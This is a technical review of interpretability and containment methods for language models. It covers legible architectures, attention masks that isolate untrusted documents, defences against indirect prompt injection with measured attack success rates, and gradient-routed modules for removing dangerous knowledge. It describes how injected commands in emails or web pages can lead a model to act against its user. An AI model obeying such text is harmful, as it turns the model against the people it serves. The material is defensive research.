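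A small example shows why that is suspicious. SoLU turns $(4,4,0,0)$ into about $(1.96, 1.96, 0, 0)$ and the weaker $(1,1,0,0)$ into about $(0.37, 0.37, 0, 0)$. Layer normalisation then subtracts the average and divides by the spread, so both become $(1,1,-1,-1)$. The weak signal therefore looks negligible where researchers read the neurons but reaches the next layer at full strength.

The neurons did become easier to label. Evaluators spent a minute or two on each one without knowing which model it came from, and the share they could plausibly explain rose from about 35% to 60% in models of up to 40 layers. In the 50-billion-parameter model it rose only from 33% to 42%. But they judged each neuron by the passages where it fired most strongly, and the hidden concepts would be in the weak activations. In an informal check that was not blinded, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand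 examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", and found many more unrelated ones after the normalisation than before it. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron that seems to respond to a single concept when it fires strongly may not do so in general.

They still considered the change an improvement, since it let them understand neurons they had made no progress on before. But it could create false confidence if used for oversight. The return to normal performance is a reason for concern, because it fits the idea that the suppressed concepts were useful and were still passing through the model.

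### Models that convert to code

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) had earlier imposed a much stricter separation, which lets software rewrite the trained model as a Python program. The residual stream becomes a list of named variables, each in its own slot, and every component adds a new variable instead of changing an old one. An attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. It uses a table to match each query value to one key value, then attends to the nearest position with that key value and copies the value variable from that position. Other heads count matches, and each feed-forward layer is a lookup table with two inputs. A slot for a categorical variable always holds a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so its vector length is constant, which is the condition Menary and colleagues set for preventing normalisation from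 leaking information.

Because these choices are all-or-nothing, training starts with weighted mixtures of the options and gradually shifts the weight toward one of them. The final program uses the most likely option for each choice.

In one toy task, the model reads a string such as "a1b2b2a" and must output the number that followed the earlier "a". The learned program does this with a previous-token head and an induction head, the pair that transformers usually use for copying, but here a reader can see both heads in the code.

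The programs got more than 99% of output tokens right on five of seven standard exercises, with inputs of at most 16 tokens. The method also worked on a real language task, labelling the names of people, places and organisations in news text. It scored 76.1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed names and false alarms, against 70.5 for a standard transformer.

It was less accurate at ranking symbols by frequency, getting 75.7% of tokens right. With longer inputs and larger vocabularies, the programs fell more than 50 percentage points behind standard transformers in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mostly blame the training method, because a person can write a perfect program in the same format for many of the tasks. The code could also be long and strange. The program for one bracket-matching task ran to 9,975 lines, or 892 after automatic pruning, and a sorting program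 relied partly on rules of thumb, such as checking whether the input contained a 1.

*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) retested the method and scored whole answers as well as single tokens. The best initial program for frequency ranking got 82.9% of tokens right but only 16.5% of whole answers. For addition, the figures were 75.1% and 2.7%.

They also give the best example of why readable code is useful. One program, which counts how often each symbol occurs, got every test case right. A formal verifier then found that it answered "six" when given seven copies of the symbol 4. The code showed that the program had counted seven correctly but had no label for seven, because no training example had needed one. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five models. All five were right on all 335,922 possible inputs in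 the range, a kind of guarantee that the methods covered so far can't offer.

The method didn't extend far. For a related counting task, the verifier took about 100 minutes on inputs of length seven and failed to finish length eight in eight hours. The frequency-ranking programs had over 2,000 lines, and Lee and colleagues could explain particular errors but not the whole algorithm. Converting a model to discrete choices could also destroy what it had learned. One addition model got 90.5% of answers right before conversion, and the program extracted from it got 14.2%. Lee and colleagues also tried their own version of a later variant, Adaptive Transformer Programs, on frequency ranking, and it did worse than the original method.

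Oskin (2026) carried the idea over to language modelling in *Legible-by-Construction*, training a model that matches a conventional baseline and whose feed-forward units are all named logical operations on sets. People can see which named units combined to produce a given token. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports that a further training pressure makes the units more independent without reducing quality, so that a concept becomes a single unit that people can edit. These results largely answer the objection that readable models can't handle language. However, Lee and colleagues could read every operation in programs for inputs of seven symbols and still not explain how a whole program worked, and that difficulty remains.

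## Attention masks that decide which text may influence which

Kerce and Fox's separate streams divide a model by component, so they don't distinguish a trusted instruction from a stranger's email. An attention mask can treat the two differently, because it determines which positions in a text can draw information from which others. Language models that generate text from left to right already use a mask that prevents each token from attending to later ones. Further rules can stop one passage from influencing another, but only if they also block indirect influence through other parts of the text.

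### What a hard mask guarantees

Let $s_{ij}$ be the score that a head at position $i$ gives to position $j$. A hard mask adds a number $M_{ij}$ to it before the softmax:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,s_{ij}+M_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{\,s_{ik}+M_{ik}}}.$$

$M_{ij}$ is 0 where position $i$ may attend to position $j$ and minus infinity where it may not. Since $e^{-\infty}=0$, the forbidden position gets a weight of exactly zero. It also adds nothing to the softmax denominator, so its score can't affect the other positions' weights, whereas it can with Draye and colleagues' learned gates.

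This removes one direct link. To find out what can still get through, Li and Guo (2026), in *Hasse Diagrams for Attention*, write the permitted links as a table $P$ of ones and zeros. $P_{ij}=1$ if information at position $i$ can reach position $j$ within one layer, either because $j$ may attend to $i$ or because $i$ and $j$ are the same position, whose contents the residual stream carries to the next layer. Feed-forward layers and normalisation work on one position at a time, so they add no links. Information can get from $i$ to $j$ in two layers if some position $k$ can receive it from $i$ and pass it to $j$. Multiplying the table by itself, and counting any positive result as 1, gives all these two-layer links. The table for $L$ layers is $P^L$, calculated the same way.

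Suppose a text has three segments, A, B and C. B may read A, and C may read B, but the mask forbids C to read A. With rows for where information starts and columns for where it arrives,

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\0&1&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The zero in the top right corner has become a one. If A contains a phone number, B's positions can copy it into their residual streams in the first layer, and C can copy it from B in the second. A one-layer model would not have this leak, because C could attend only to B's original embeddings.

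C is independent of A only if no chain of permitted links leads from A to C. Here the designer has to stop B from reading A or stop C from reading B. A mask is safe in general if it is transitive, meaning that whenever C may read B and B may read A, C may also read A. Then $P^2=P$, so adding layers opens no new routes, and a missing link means no influence.

One exception can undo a mask. *Sparse Text Diffusion under Dual Budgets* (2026) points out that a single position that can read, and be read by, every other position connects any two positions within two layers. A mask also shows only where influence is impossible, not how much influence passes along the paths it leaves open, as *Post-Boundary Bridge* (2026) notes.

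### Masking a document

A prompt might contain system instructions from the developer, then a retrieved document, then the user's question. The ordinary left-to-right mask already prevents the document from changing the hidden states of the instructions, which come first, but the document can still affect the question and the answer.

If a designer blocks only the answer from attending to the document, information from the document can still reach the answer through the question, whose positions attend to the document. Ho and colleagues suspected this kind of leak when their software hid parts of a prompt that the model had already processed. Full isolation requires blocking every position outside the document from attending to it, in every head and layer.

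*What the Model Cannot See* (2026) applies that rule to six models, from Gemma-3-4B to gpt-oss-120B, which has about 120 billion parameters. Replacing the hidden passage with any other of the same length left every activation outside it bit-for-bit identical. The lengths must match because a longer passage shifts the position numbers of everything after it, which can itself reveal information. Models that mix attention with recurrent layers needed an extra step, since recurrent layers carry information forward without using attention scores.

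The drawback of isolation in the same tests was that the masked models answered none of the eight questions about facts stated only in the passage, while the ordinary models answered all eight.

A mask can also block influence in the wrong direction. *Can AI Keep a Secret?* (2025) gives each token a trust level and lets a position read only positions at the same or a lower level. The rule is transitive, so blocked text cannot reach a position indirectly through other positions. As printed, the rule protects secrets in the system instructions by keeping untrusted text from reading trusted text, but trusted positions can still read a malicious document. Protecting against hostile commands requires the opposite rule, and an answer that has to count as trusted could then not read any documents.

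### Why commands and data look alike

Someone who can edit a web page or send an email can include a sentence that looks like an instruction. If a model reads the text on a user's behalf and obeys that sentence, the attack is called indirect prompt injection.

The model has little information about where a piece of text came from. It looks up the same embedding for "delete" whether the word comes from the developer or from a stranger. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) adds that attention scores depend only on the hidden states at the two positions, with no term for where either came from. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) compared a collection of system prompts with 50,000 user messages. Depending on the model's vocabulary, 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also appeared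 in the messages.

Developers put markers around each part of a prompt and train models to respect them. But the model still has to infer each token's role from context, and it can get this wrong. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Ye and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers to read each token's apparent source from the model's hidden states. The more an injected command resembled the user's own words in these hidden states, the more often the attack succeeded.

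### ASIDE: marking the source

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, make the source visible from the first layer on. The application labels each piece of its input as instruction or data. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings, while the program rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, taking the numbers in pairs:

$$(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4,\dots)\;\mapsto\;(-x_2,\,x_1,\,-x_4,\,x_3,\dots).$$

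The new vector has the same length as the old one and is perpendicular to it. The application rotates the vectors for everything in a document, so nobody can undo the rotation by writing particular words there. The method adds no parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to use the difference. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions, none of them attacks.

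The researchers tested ASIDE on six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The comparison models had the same fine-tuning, with markers and a written explanation of which part was data. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. ASIDE raised every model's score, with gains ranging from 12 percentage points for Llama 2 7B (from 68.7% to 81.0%) to 44 points for Mistral 7B.

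ASIDE mostly preserved general performance. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers with those of an older system, every ASIDE model scored within three points of its comparison model. Mistral is a doubtful case, because the share of instructions it carried out in the separation test fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. Zverev and colleagues attribute the drop to an unreliable measure, but some of Mistral's large gain may come from its following fewer instructions.

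Averaged over the six models, attacks hidden in data succeeded less often:

| Test | Markers and explanation | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-domain | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-domain | 45.0% | 36.0% |

The results behind these averages vary widely by model and test. In the last row, nearly all the improvement comes from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. The other four models averaged about 50% before and 49% after. When a user attacked the system instructions directly, the rate fell by about nine points on two tests, by three on another and not at all on the fourth.

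Zverev and colleagues also tested the effect of the rotation alone by giving the injected tokens ordinary, unrotated instruction embeddings in the trained model. With nothing else changed, the model carried out the injected instruction almost twice as often.

But ASIDE does not block any path. Every position can still attend to the document, and the rotated vectors pass through the same layers as everything else. The rotation is a reliable label, and training determines how the model responds to it.

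That response may not carry over to other uses. Zverev and colleagues limited their experiments to single exchanges. Shilov and colleagues later adapted ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model with about 20 billion parameters. The adapted model kept its accuracy on questions asked without examples. With five worked examples in the prompt, however, its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 68.3% to 52.1%. It also largely lost the ability to call tools, and completed about 10% of the tasks on AgentDojo, a test of AI agents. They suspect that the narrow training data caused these losses.

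### Turning attention down instead of off

Shilov and colleagues' own method is closer to a mask. For each head, training sets a gate between 0 and 1 for every combination of reader and source, such as trusted text reading untrusted text. The gate multiplies the attention weight before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. If a head would otherwise split its attention equally between the user's request and a document, a gate of 0.1 on the document cuts its share from 50% to about 9%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the method trains only 46,080 gates and keeps the rest of the model frozen.

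They then trained an attacking model against each defence and recorded the highest success rate of any attacker:

| Model | No defence | SecAlign (fine-tuning) | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

With the gates, the models scored about as well as the originals on knowledge and arithmetic tests. On two benchmarks for agents that use tools, Llama-3.3-70B completed slightly more AgentDojo tasks with the gates than without them, but its completion rate on AgentDyn fell from 33.7% to 18.3%.

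These gates never close completely, so they cannot guarantee that an attack will fail. An attack program with full access to GPT-OSS-20B's weights still succeeded in half of cases, though it needed about three times as much computation as without the gates.

Gating can also weaken oversight, because a model that ignores an attack may fail to report it. Most heads learned to attend less to untrusted text, but a minority learned to attend more to it. With only that minority's gates active, GPT-OSS-20B flagged 28% of injected instructions in a set of emails, compared with 11% for the original model. With all the gates active, it flagged 3%.

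Zhang and colleagues use four source labels instead of two, and add a learned number to the attention score for each pair of labels. They describe the result as a structural boundary and report almost no successful attacks on four datasets. But a finite penalty only reduces an attention weight without making it zero. The strong penalty also applies only where the model's output attends to external text. If the user's question comes after a document, the question can attend to the document and the output can attend to the question, so the document could still influence the output even if the strong penalty were infinite.

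### Segments and trees

Masks based on the parts of a prompt began as a way to improve accuracy. Katz, Ringel and colleagues (2024) observed in *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs* that a model has the whole prompt before it starts to answer, so it doesn't need to process each part strictly from left to right. Their mask lets every token attend to all of its own segment and all earlier ones. Tokens in the system instructions still can't attend to the user's text, so software can compute the instructions' hidden states once and reuse them.

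On eight tests of everyday reasoning, average accuracy rose for all seven models, for example from 63.3% to 68.6% for Llama-3.2-1B and from 84.1% to 85.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. The models had to be fine-tuned with the new mask. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with the ordinary mask and then tested it with the new one, its average accuracy was close to 0%.

This mask adds attention links without removing any, so it adds no security restriction. When the model processes the user's text and the answer, it can still attend to everything it could before. A sentence at the end of a segment can now also change how the model represents the beginning of that segment.

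Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, use a mask to stop some parts of a request from influencing others. Their model sorts legal documents by answering several multiple-choice questions about each one. The request forms a tree, with the document at the root, the questions below it, and each question's options below that question. The mask lets each of these blocks attend only to itself and the blocks above it on its branch.

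This mask is transitive, because anything above a block's parent is also above the block. One question therefore can't influence the answer to another, even indirectly. Blocks at the same level also share position numbers, so the length of one question doesn't affect the answer to the next.

Antunes and colleagues checked this on a trained model with 110 million adjustable parameters and 197 million frozen ones. With the mask in place, changing one question did not change the values computed for another at all. When they removed the mask, the same change altered those values by at least 3.9. Shuffling the options never changed the model's chosen answer, but it changed the answer of a small ordinary language model, used without further training, on 41% of the questions.

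Isolation did little harm here, because no question depended on the others. When options need to be compared, a small extra network compares them after the masked layers. An email assistant could use the same tree to stop one message from affecting how the model represents the others. But the document at the root still influences every question, and Antunes and colleagues warn that short additions to it can flip the answers of models of this kind.

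### The argument that separation is impossible

Pant and colleagues argue that, without enforced separation, no defence inside the model can be perfect. They consider the decisions through which a model exercises authority, such as refusing a request, calling a tool or writing to memory. Their condition is that these decisions may depend on what untrusted text *means* but not on how it is worded or encoded. If $u$ and $u'$ mean the same, then for any trusted instructions $s$,

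$$\text{decisions}(s,u)=\text{decisions}(s,u').$$

The argument assumes that trusted and untrusted text pass through the same layers, that nothing unforgeable keeps them apart, and that the decisions come out of this shared computation. It then has three steps:

1. No test of a hidden state can always tell which source it came from if the two sources sometimes produce the same states. When both sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is half the overlap between the two distributions, so a 10% overlap means at least 5% errors. For raw embeddings the overlap is certain, since both sources use the same words. For deeper layers Pant and colleagues assume it.
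2. The positions that produce the decisions give some attention to untrusted text, so that text enters the computation.
3. There are endless ways to word the same content, and training covers only finitely many. Correct behaviour on those examples doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

This supports the useful conclusion that training on examples can't by itself certify a model against every wording. Pant and colleagues then argue in their proof that because nothing guarantees the right decision on some unseen wording, the model gets it wrong. That doesn't follow, since a model that refused every request would meet the condition while using one embedding space for everything.

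The condition is also not quite the same as resistance to prompt injection, since a model that obeyed every command in every document, however worded, would satisfy it too. Pant and colleagues tested five kinds of injection on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused the harmful request under all five. Only the style of the answers changed, which the researchers acknowledge is not a violation. For actual violations, they rely on published attacks against other models.

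The result doesn't apply to models with hard masks, because the argument assumes there are none. Pant and colleagues also exempt models with separate encoders for the two kinds of text, and systems in which outside software makes the decisions. They exempt ASIDE too, because an attacker can't forge the rotation. This last exemption seems wrong, because the model learns how to treat rotated tokens from a finite set of examples, so the third step of the argument fully applies.

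### Using a document without obeying it

Hard masks avoid this problem in only a few cases. Pant and colleagues acknowledge that a model whose decisions gave no attention to untrusted text would be useless, and the eight unanswered questions in the masking experiment illustrate why. A summary has to depend on the document, and a payment on the amount in the invoice. A mask acts on positions, so it can't let the amount through and block a command in the same sentence.

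Some tasks require a model to follow instructions it finds in an outside source. Shilov and colleagues give the example of installing a software package. They say that strict separation suits only content meant purely as data, and that someone still has to decide which sources to trust.

A designer can avoid part of the problem by having one component read the document and another act, with only a limited message between them. Antunes and colleagues' model could serve as the reader because it returns probabilities over a fixed list of options and never writes text. In one trial, it sorted legal documents into 28 types and agreed with the existing classifier 91.2% of the time. If the acting component receives only the chosen type, the message carries less than five bits, far too little for a new command. A hostile document could still be sent to the wrong department, and the approach fails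 for any task that requires more than a choice from a list.

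## Training removable modules for chosen capabilities

An attention mask controls what a model can use from its prompt, but has no effect on what the model learned in training. A model trained on thousands of virology papers can answer questions about viruses with no document in its prompt. Gradient routing instead restricts which parameters learn from text on a sensitive subject. Developers label that text, let it update only a chosen group of parameters, and delete the group from any copy of the model that should lack the ability.

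### A core and one module

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*. Ordinary training works out how the loss $L$ depends on a quantity $v$ inside the network by adding up the effects of $v$ on every quantity $u$ computed directly from it. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a weight $\alpha$, which can differ from one training example to the next:

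$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_u \alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. If an $\alpha$ is 0, no gradient passes back along that connection, and parameters that affect the loss only through it don't change. The forward computation stays the same either way.

Take a toy network with a core and one removable module, which read the same input and add their outputs. Setting $g=1$ stands for general text, with the right answer 1, and setting $v=1$ stands for virology, with the right answer 2. The network computes

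$$\hat y=(c_g+a_g)\,g+(c_v+a_v)\,v,$$

where $c$ marks the core's weights and $a$ the module's, all starting at zero. On a virology example, $c_v$ and $a_v$ have the same gradient, because the output depends only on their sum. Ordinary training therefore raises both to 1, and deleting the module leaves half the ability behind. With gradient routing, general examples update only the core and labelled virology examples update only the module. Training ends with $c_g=1$, $a_v=2$ and the other two weights still at zero. Deleting the module then leaves the general answer correct and turns the virology answer into 0.

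If half the virology examples are missing their labels, and unlabelled examples update both the module and the core, the module's virology weight rises on every example and the core's rises only on the unlabelled half. The module therefore learns twice as much virology as the core before the error disappears.

| Training | Core's virology weight | Module's virology weight | Virology answer without the module |
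|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Routed, all labelled | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Routed, half labelled | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Filtered, half labelled | 2 | no module | 2 |

Data filtering, in the last row, discards the labelled examples and trains an ordinary network on the rest. The core then learns the whole answer from the unlabelled examples. In the routed network, the module has already reduced the error on those examples, so the core has less to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

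*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) gives a reason why real networks might do better than the toy model. Shared neurons are active on every document, so updates from all the other text interfere with their learning of a fact that appears in only one place. Neurons that are active on few documents suffer less interference and fit the fact first. The shared neurons then have no error left to correct, and training on other text gradually erases what they had learned of the fact.

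### First tests

Cloud and colleagues began with a small image network that compresses a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. They routed the digits 0–4 to one half of these numbers and 5–9 to the other. A separate decoder that received only the second half could rebuild 5–9 but produced nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4.

In a language model with 303 million parameters, researchers routed the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. The tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, none of which had been routed. So labeling one token can also bring related tokens into the same dimension, as absorption predicts.

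To test removal, they trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They added extra neurons, routed selected tokens from the labelled stories to them, deleted the neurons, and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a post that argues for the method, reports that with half the forest stories labelled, this raised the loss on forest stories by about 0.5, compared with 0.3 for filtering out the labelled stories. But the loss on all other stories also rose, and routing more text raised it further. When all the forest stories were labelled, filtering resisted retraining best. After allowing for the general damage, gradient routing did only as well as RMU, a conventional method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations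 of the forbidden subject.

A larger test routed 20 virology-related tokens to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on dangerous biology text and by 1.94 on general text, so it initially did more harm to the abilities the researchers wanted to keep. After they fine-tuned the model on general text for 32 steps and retrained it on two biology examples, the remaining increases were 0.18 on biology and 0.03 on general text. The removal was selective by then, but the starting point was weak, and retraining on two examples is a very weak attempt to recover the capability.

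### Masking parameters instead of activations

Some of the general damage came from where Cloud and colleagues applied the mask. A feed-forward layer turns its input $x$ into neuron activations $z=f(W_1x)$ and writes $W_2z$ to the residual stream. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output, the gradients for the two matrices are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_2}=\delta z^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_1}=\big[(W_2^{\top}\delta)\odot f'(W_1x)\big]x^{\top},$$

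where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Cloud and colleagues set the gradient at $z$ to zero for the core's neurons. That blocks learning in $W_1$, but the expression for $W_2$ doesn't involve the gradient at $z$ at all. A labelled virology example therefore still changes the weights through which core neurons write to the stream. The mask also stops the error signal from passing through core neurons to earlier layers, which distorts the training of the removable neurons there.

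In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compute every gradient normally, then zero the gradients of the core's *parameters* just before the update. This method, called selective gradient masking (SGTM), protects $W_2$ as well as $W_1$ and gives the removable parts of earlier layers the full error signal. They also mask every layer, whereas the original experiments let many layers learn from all the data.

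SGTM treats three kinds of training text differently:

- Text labelled as sensitive runs through the whole network but updates only the removable parameters.
- Text confidently labelled as general runs with the removable parameters set to zero, so the core learns to work without them.
- Everything else trains the whole network in the ordinary way.

The removable part of each layer is one attention head out of 32, along with 64 feed-forward neurons out of 2,048 or 4,096.

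### What SGTM removed

The first experiment removed Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Shilov and colleagues left some of the Spanish unlabelled. To measure how much of it the core had learned, they trained ordinary models on all the English and varying amounts of Spanish, then found the amount that gave the same Spanish loss as the ablated SGTM model. When a fifth of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, the ablated model matched an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage by this measure was 965,000 divided by 144 million, or 0.7%. It stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

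Those figures may be too low. Deleting neurons can give some tokens extremely low probabilities, which raises the loss without removing much knowledge. In their other experiments, the researchers corrected for this by adjusting the model's overall preference for each token after the deletion, but they didn't do so when measuring leakage. The gradients provide more direct support. In a trained model run without masks, Spanish text produced much stronger updates to the removable parameters than English text did, while the core's parameters received updates of similar size from both languages.

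The second experiment removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which assigns one topic to a whole article, so articles on medicine or chemistry could still contain biology. The researchers compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removes biology articles, and a strict one, which also removes medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Converted to compute ratios, the results were:

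| Text | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (to remove) | 0.01 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| General knowledge | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.15 |

The filtered models exceed 1 on general knowledge because filtering freed training steps for more general text. SGTM has a compute penalty of 5% or 6% relative to an unfiltered model (the paper gives both figures) and a larger one relative to a filtered model. But it removes slightly more biology than either filter and keeps much more of the neighbouring sciences than the strict one. Cloud and colleagues' version of gradient routing had a far larger compute penalty on this task, ending training with about the same losses as a weakly filtered model a fifth of the way through.

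Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss matched the unfiltered model's. This took 50 steps for the model that had unlearned biology through RMU, 325 for the weakly filtered model, and 350 each for the SGTM and strictly filtered models. Among models with equal general performance, the SGTM model's loss initially fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, so some of the removal was probably superficial.

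The larger problem for access control is that the model was bad at biology even before ablation, with a compute ratio of only 0.15, so a hospital given the full version would have gained little. Enlarging the removable part to 256 neurons and letting biology text update the embeddings and the $W_2$ matrices raised the ratio to 0.70. Deleting the removable part still lowered it to 0.12.

### How GRAM works

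Roland and colleagues, whose modular networks served earlier to introduce the compute ratio, set out to make both versions useful. In their design, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules or GRAM, each subject's module consists of a small feed-forward network in every layer. The feed-forward step becomes

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}).$$

$E_1$ is the core's feed-forward network and $E_2,\dots,E_N$ are the modules. Each switch $m_i$ is 0 or 1, and $m_1$ is always 1. The core also includes the attention layers, embeddings and normalisation, which have no modules of their own.

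Training alternates between auxiliary batches and core batches. An auxiliary batch runs through the core and one subject's module. It always updates the module, and it also updates the core with probability $p_{\text{as}}$, the "auxiliary spread". A core batch contains general text and always updates the core. With probability $p_{\text{cr}}$, the "core robustness", it also activates and updates a randomly chosen module. A third setting, $p_{\text{af}}$, controls how often each subject comes up.

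If the toy network's core learns from a share $q$ of the virology examples, it ends up with $q/(1+q)$ of the answer, which is a third at $q=0.5$. Roland and colleagues measured the trade-off between learning a subject and isolating it in models with 26 million parameters trained on children's stories. Raising $p_{\text{as}}$ from 0 to 1 improved the compute ratio from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories and from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics whose module was on. It also raised the ratio on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89, and to 0.97 after fine-tuning, so those topics were barely removed. They chose 0.3 for stories and 0.5 for realistic text. In the realistic experiments, the general weights were frozen on only half the batches of sensitive text, although Anthropic's summary for general readers, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, describes them simply as frozen on such text.

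Core robustness addresses the problem that modules would otherwise never run on general text. At $p_{\text{cr}}=0$, the core scored 0.98 alone but 0.87 with a module switched on. Between 0.4 and 0.8, both scores were about 0.93. At 1, the core always trained with a module present and came to depend on it, so its score alone fell to 0.79.

### One run instead of five

The main story experiment gave a module to each of four topics, such as alien encounters, and treated the other 44 as general. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five separately filtered models, one for the general stories alone and one for each topic added to them. They also tested two kinds of fine-tuned branch and MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about forbidden text. FT-Full fine-tunes a separate copy of the model for each topic. FT-LoRA keeps one frozen core and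 trains a low-rank adapter for each topic, a small correction to each feed-forward matrix formed by multiplying two thin matrices. The compute ratios were:

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| FT-LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
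| FT-Full | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely approximates filtering in every column. But filtering itself leaves a ratio of 0.78, because stories about aliens share most of their language with other stories. In one sample, the story opened with a boy waking to a strange whirring sound. The model continued it with a small glowing alien when it had the alien module, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it didn't.

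A more realistic experiment trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp each had about 40 million further tokens, or 0.25% of the total. Each also had its own module, a tenth as wide as the core's feed-forward network. Lisp stood in for a company's private code. GRAM and FT-LoRA both performed about as well as filtering on general, retained and removed subjects, and both resisted fine-tuning. MaxEnt lowered performance on the removed subjects, but fine-tuning restored most of it.

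GRAM produced all five versions with the compute of one ordinary training run, while filtering needed five runs and five stored models. GRAM's four modules can in principle be switched on and off in 16 combinations. With all four on, its virology score was the same as with the virology module alone, even though no more than one module was ever on during training. Switching on all the FT-LoRA adapters together lowered performance in every category. Roland and colleagues don't know why GRAM's modules combine better than the adapters.

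How much compute GRAM saves depends on how many versions of a model a developer needs. For a single restricted model, one filtered run takes no more compute than GRAM and is simpler. The number of subjects might also be a limit, though results on stories were encouraging. As the number of modules rose from 4 to 20, performance stayed at about 0.88 on general stories and about 0.9 on retained topics, while removal became slightly less effective.

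### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the realistic experiment at seven model sizes, with more training text for larger models. With filtering, GRAM and FT-LoRA, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew, while general performance stayed near the baseline. They suggest that a small model improves on virology text mostly by learning ordinary language, which it can also learn from general text. A large baseline model also learns virology itself, which a restricted model can't do.

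The ratio compares each restricted model with an unrestricted one of the same size. In the post announcing the work, Roland and colleagues point out that larger restricted models are still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones in absolute terms. The absolute figure is the one that matters to someone worried about a dangerous level of ability.

Resistance to fine-tuning also grows with model size partly because of how the test is designed. The attacker always gets half a million tokens per subject, which is roughly 22% of what the 50-million-parameter baseline saw on each subject but only 0.2% of what the 5-billion-parameter baseline saw. A fixed amount of text would recover a smaller share of the gap in larger models even if the removal were no more thorough.

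The largest sizes, 2 and 5 billion parameters, had one run each, and GRAM's score on retained virology at 5 billion is unusually high. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how the training program combined small batches into one update. At smaller sizes, the program diluted the modules' gradients, and the researchers compensated by showing the modules sensitive text three or four times as often. At 5 billion, they removed the dilution but kept the extra text. The score therefore can't be used as evidence that GRAM improves with size.

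### When half the labels are missing

Real training data doesn't have a correct subject label on every document. Roland and colleagues tested how methods handle missing labels by hiding half the labels when training models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and FT-LoRA treated unlabelled text as general, while GRAM ran it through the core and every module and updated them all. With all modules deleted, GRAM's compute ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for each of the other two methods. Its general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99.

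This is GRAM's clearest advantage, and it agrees with the results for SGTM and the original method. The experiment measured only the version with every module deleted, so it doesn't establish the announcement's further conclusion that modules unrelated to a text learn far less from it than the relevant one. Some of the virology knowledge from unlabelled text could have ended up in the cybersecurity module without changing the score. A customer cleared only for cybersecurity would then receive some virology knowledge too.

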